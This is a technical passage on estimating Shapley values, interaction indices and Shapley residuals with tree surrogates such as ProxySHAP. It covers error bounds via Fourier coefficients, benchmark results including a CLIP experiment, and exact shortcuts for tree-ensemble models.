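The correction works well for Shapley values. In the comparison of estimators by Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, it reduced the mean squared error of a tree surrogate by factors of 1.4 to 12 across all eight games.

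The correction can make interaction estimates worse. A tree surrogate gives a score of exactly zero to every set of features that never appear together on a path, whereas the correction adds noise to almost every score. The bound on that noise grows like d^(k−1) for interactions of order k. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction only for games with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of evaluations is much larger than d^(k−1). In their experiments with medium-sized games, the second condition meant more than 10,000 evaluations. Given enough evaluations, the correction improved estimates of pairwise Shapley interactions in games with up to 90 features, but made estimates of three-way interactions worse in games with more than 30.

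The benchmark covered 30 predictions from each of 54 datasets, and the games had 12 to 1,776 features. ProxySHAP had the lowest errors overall, but *KernelSHAP-IQ* did better on some games with about 30 features and large budgets. For games with more than 1,000 features, ProxySHAP was much more accurate with 2,000 trees of depth 3 than with the default of 100 trees of depth 6.

The team acknowledges that the choice of datasets may favour tree surrogates. In 24 of the 54 datasets, the explained model was itself an ensemble of boosted trees. These 24 include every dataset with more than 35 features, so the other evidence for large games comes from two synthetic games and from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image.

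In the CLIP experiment, the team explained 200 image–text pairs, each with about 60 to 72 features (image patches and pieces of text). They added or removed features in order of estimated importance and measured how quickly the score changed. With 1,000 to 100,000 runs of CLIP, ProxySHAP gave better explanations for the time it took than ProxySPEX or the regression that earlier researchers had used. The correction made the calculation about ten times as slow and did not improve the result. The experiment is better evidence for tree surrogates in general, because CLIP is not a tree model. But it measures the quality of the explanations indirectly, since nobody can compute the true interactions of a game of this kind with 60 features.

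### From a surrogate to the residual

These methods all estimate coefficients or interaction indices, but their surrogates can also approximate the whole Shapley residual. This requires only replacing v̂(T) with the surrogate's Fourier coefficients ĝ(T) in the closed form for ‖r_i‖². If the surrogate has 200 coefficients, the sum has at most 200 terms, even for 1,000 features. Each term corresponds to one set of features, so the terms also show which interactions make the residual large.

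The coefficients can come from the recursion in *ProxySPEX* or directly from the leaves. A leaf with the value c adds

c · (−1)^|T ∩ R| / 2^(|R| + |L|)

to the coefficient of every set T on its path. In the single tree above, the last three leaves give {2, 3} the coefficient −1/8 + 2/8 + 3/8 = 1/2.

Single entries of the residual are available too. On the edge where feature i joins a coalition S, the entry is

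−2 · Σ (1 − 1/|T|) · ĝ(T) · χ_T(S), over all T that contain i

On the edge where another feature j joins S, it is

2 · Σ ĝ(T) · χ_T(S) / |T|, over all T that contain both i and j

In the running example, the entry of r_2 is −2 · (1/2) · (1/2) = −1/2 on the edge from ∅ to {2} and 2 · (1/2)/2 = 1/2 on the edge from ∅ to {3}. Both match the exact calculation. We can therefore compute any entry without storing the billions of others.

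Surrogates fitted only to the odd orders, such as OddSHAP's or the odd Gaussian processes of *ShapleyOG* (2026), are unsuitable here because they leave out the pairwise terms.

### How wrong the approximation can be

The error of the surrogate limits the error of the residual. Let e = v − g be the surrogate's error at each coalition.

1. Residuals are linear in the game, so the residual of v minus the residual of g is the residual of e.
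2. By the triangle inequality, the norms of the first two differ by at most the norm of the third.
3. By the closed form, the squared norm of the third, divided by 2^(d−1), is 4 · Σ (1 − 1/|T|) · ê(T)², over all T that contain i.
4. The weights are below 1, and by Parseval's identity the sum of all ê(T)² is the average of e(S)² over all coalitions.

The error in ‖r_i‖/2^((d−1)/2) is therefore at most twice the surrogate's root-mean-square error over all coalitions. For example, the best additive fit to the running example with equal weights has a root-mean-square error of 1/2, so the limit is 1. The fit's residual is zero and the true value for x2 is √2/2, so the error is about 0.71.

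Evaluations not used to fit the surrogate can estimate its root-mean-square error. Suppose the model predicts a probability and the error is 0.02. If the surrogate gives a feature a residual size of 0.15, the true size is between 0.11 and 0.19, so the feature interacts. If the surrogate gives 0.03, the true size could be zero.

Every coalition must be equally likely to be drawn for the held-out set. ProxySHAP normally draws a coalition's size first, which gives too much weight to very small and very large coalitions, so errors measured on its samples need reweighting. Anyone who keeps only the largest coefficients should measure the error after dropping the others. As in the single-feature test, a random sample can also miss rare but large exceptions.

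A high R² does not guarantee a small error in the residual. The root-mean-square error is √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the game's values. *SPEX* averages an R² of 0.71 on the longest reviews, which limits the residual's error to 1.08 standard deviations. This limit is not very informative, because a feature's residual size is always below 2 standard deviations. Even at an R² of 0.99, the limit is 0.2 standard deviations.

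The limit usually overstates the effect on a single feature, because it is calculated as if all of the surrogate's error came from interactions with that feature. If the error contains no terms beyond order k, its typical effect on a feature (the root mean square over all d features) is at most 2·√((k − 1)/d) times the surrogate's root-mean-square error. For 100 features and k = 5, the factor is 0.4 instead of 2. Applying the single-feature test to e measures the effect on one feature and takes four new evaluations per draw.

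### When the explained model is made of trees

If the explained model is itself an ensemble of trees, its structure can be enough to prove that a residual is zero, without any evaluations. Under the interventional value function, feature i's residual is zero at every input if i never shares a root-to-leaf path with another feature in any tree.

This follows from Lemma 1 of Kumar and colleagues, because the model is then a function of feature i plus a function of the other features. Similarly, if no path contains more than three different features, the game has no interactions above order three. Neither shortcut works for the conditional value function when features are correlated.

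The reverse does not follow, because contributions from different leaves can cancel. Suppose the model adds 1 if x1 is positive and 2 if x2 and x3 are both positive, the input is (1, 1, 1), and the only background row is (−1, −1, −1). This gives the same game as the running example. If the model consists of two trees, one for x1 and one for x2 and x3, the shortcut shows that x1 has a zero residual. If it is the single tree from the table, x1 shares a path with x2 or x3 at every leaf, so the shortcut proves nothing, although the residual is still zero. Boosted ensembles often have hundreds of trees of depth 6, in which most features share a path somewhere, so the shortcut will rarely apply to them.

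Using the actual input and background rows gives a more precise result. For each coalition, the interventional game runs the model on a mixture of the input and a background row. If both rows meet a path's conditions on a feature, that feature doesn't affect whether the mixture reaches the leaf. For example, with the background row (−1, 1, −1), x2 is positive in both rows, so only x1 and x3 affect the output and no features interact.

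For each background row and leaf, let R be the set of features for which only the input meets the path's conditions, and L the set for which only the row does. If neither meets the conditions on some feature, no mixture of the two reaches the leaf. Otherwise, the leaf formula applies unchanged. Thies and colleagues used this method with 50 background rows to calculate exact interaction indices for tree models with up to 1,776 features.

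It also gives exact Fourier coefficients, and so the exact size of every residual, as long as the paths are short enough to list their subsets. Kumar and colleagues used the interventional game in their experiments, and all three of their models were trees or tree ensembles. For such models, the practical limit of 20 to 30 features therefore doesn't apply to the norm or single entries of the residual, although the full vector would still be too large to store.

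No published benchmark seems to score estimators on the residual itself. The *shapiq* package by Muschalik and colleagues cites the residual paper, but it compares estimators on Shapley values and interaction indices. Low error on those quantities does not guarantee an accurate residual, because the residual weights the game's coefficients differently. The closest published measure is the R² over random coalitions that *SPEX* and *ProxySPEX* report, since it limits the error of the residual. Most of the data for a direct benchmark already exist. Thies and colleagues evaluated every coalition for games with up to 25 features, and the leaf formula could supply exact residuals for larger games with tree models.
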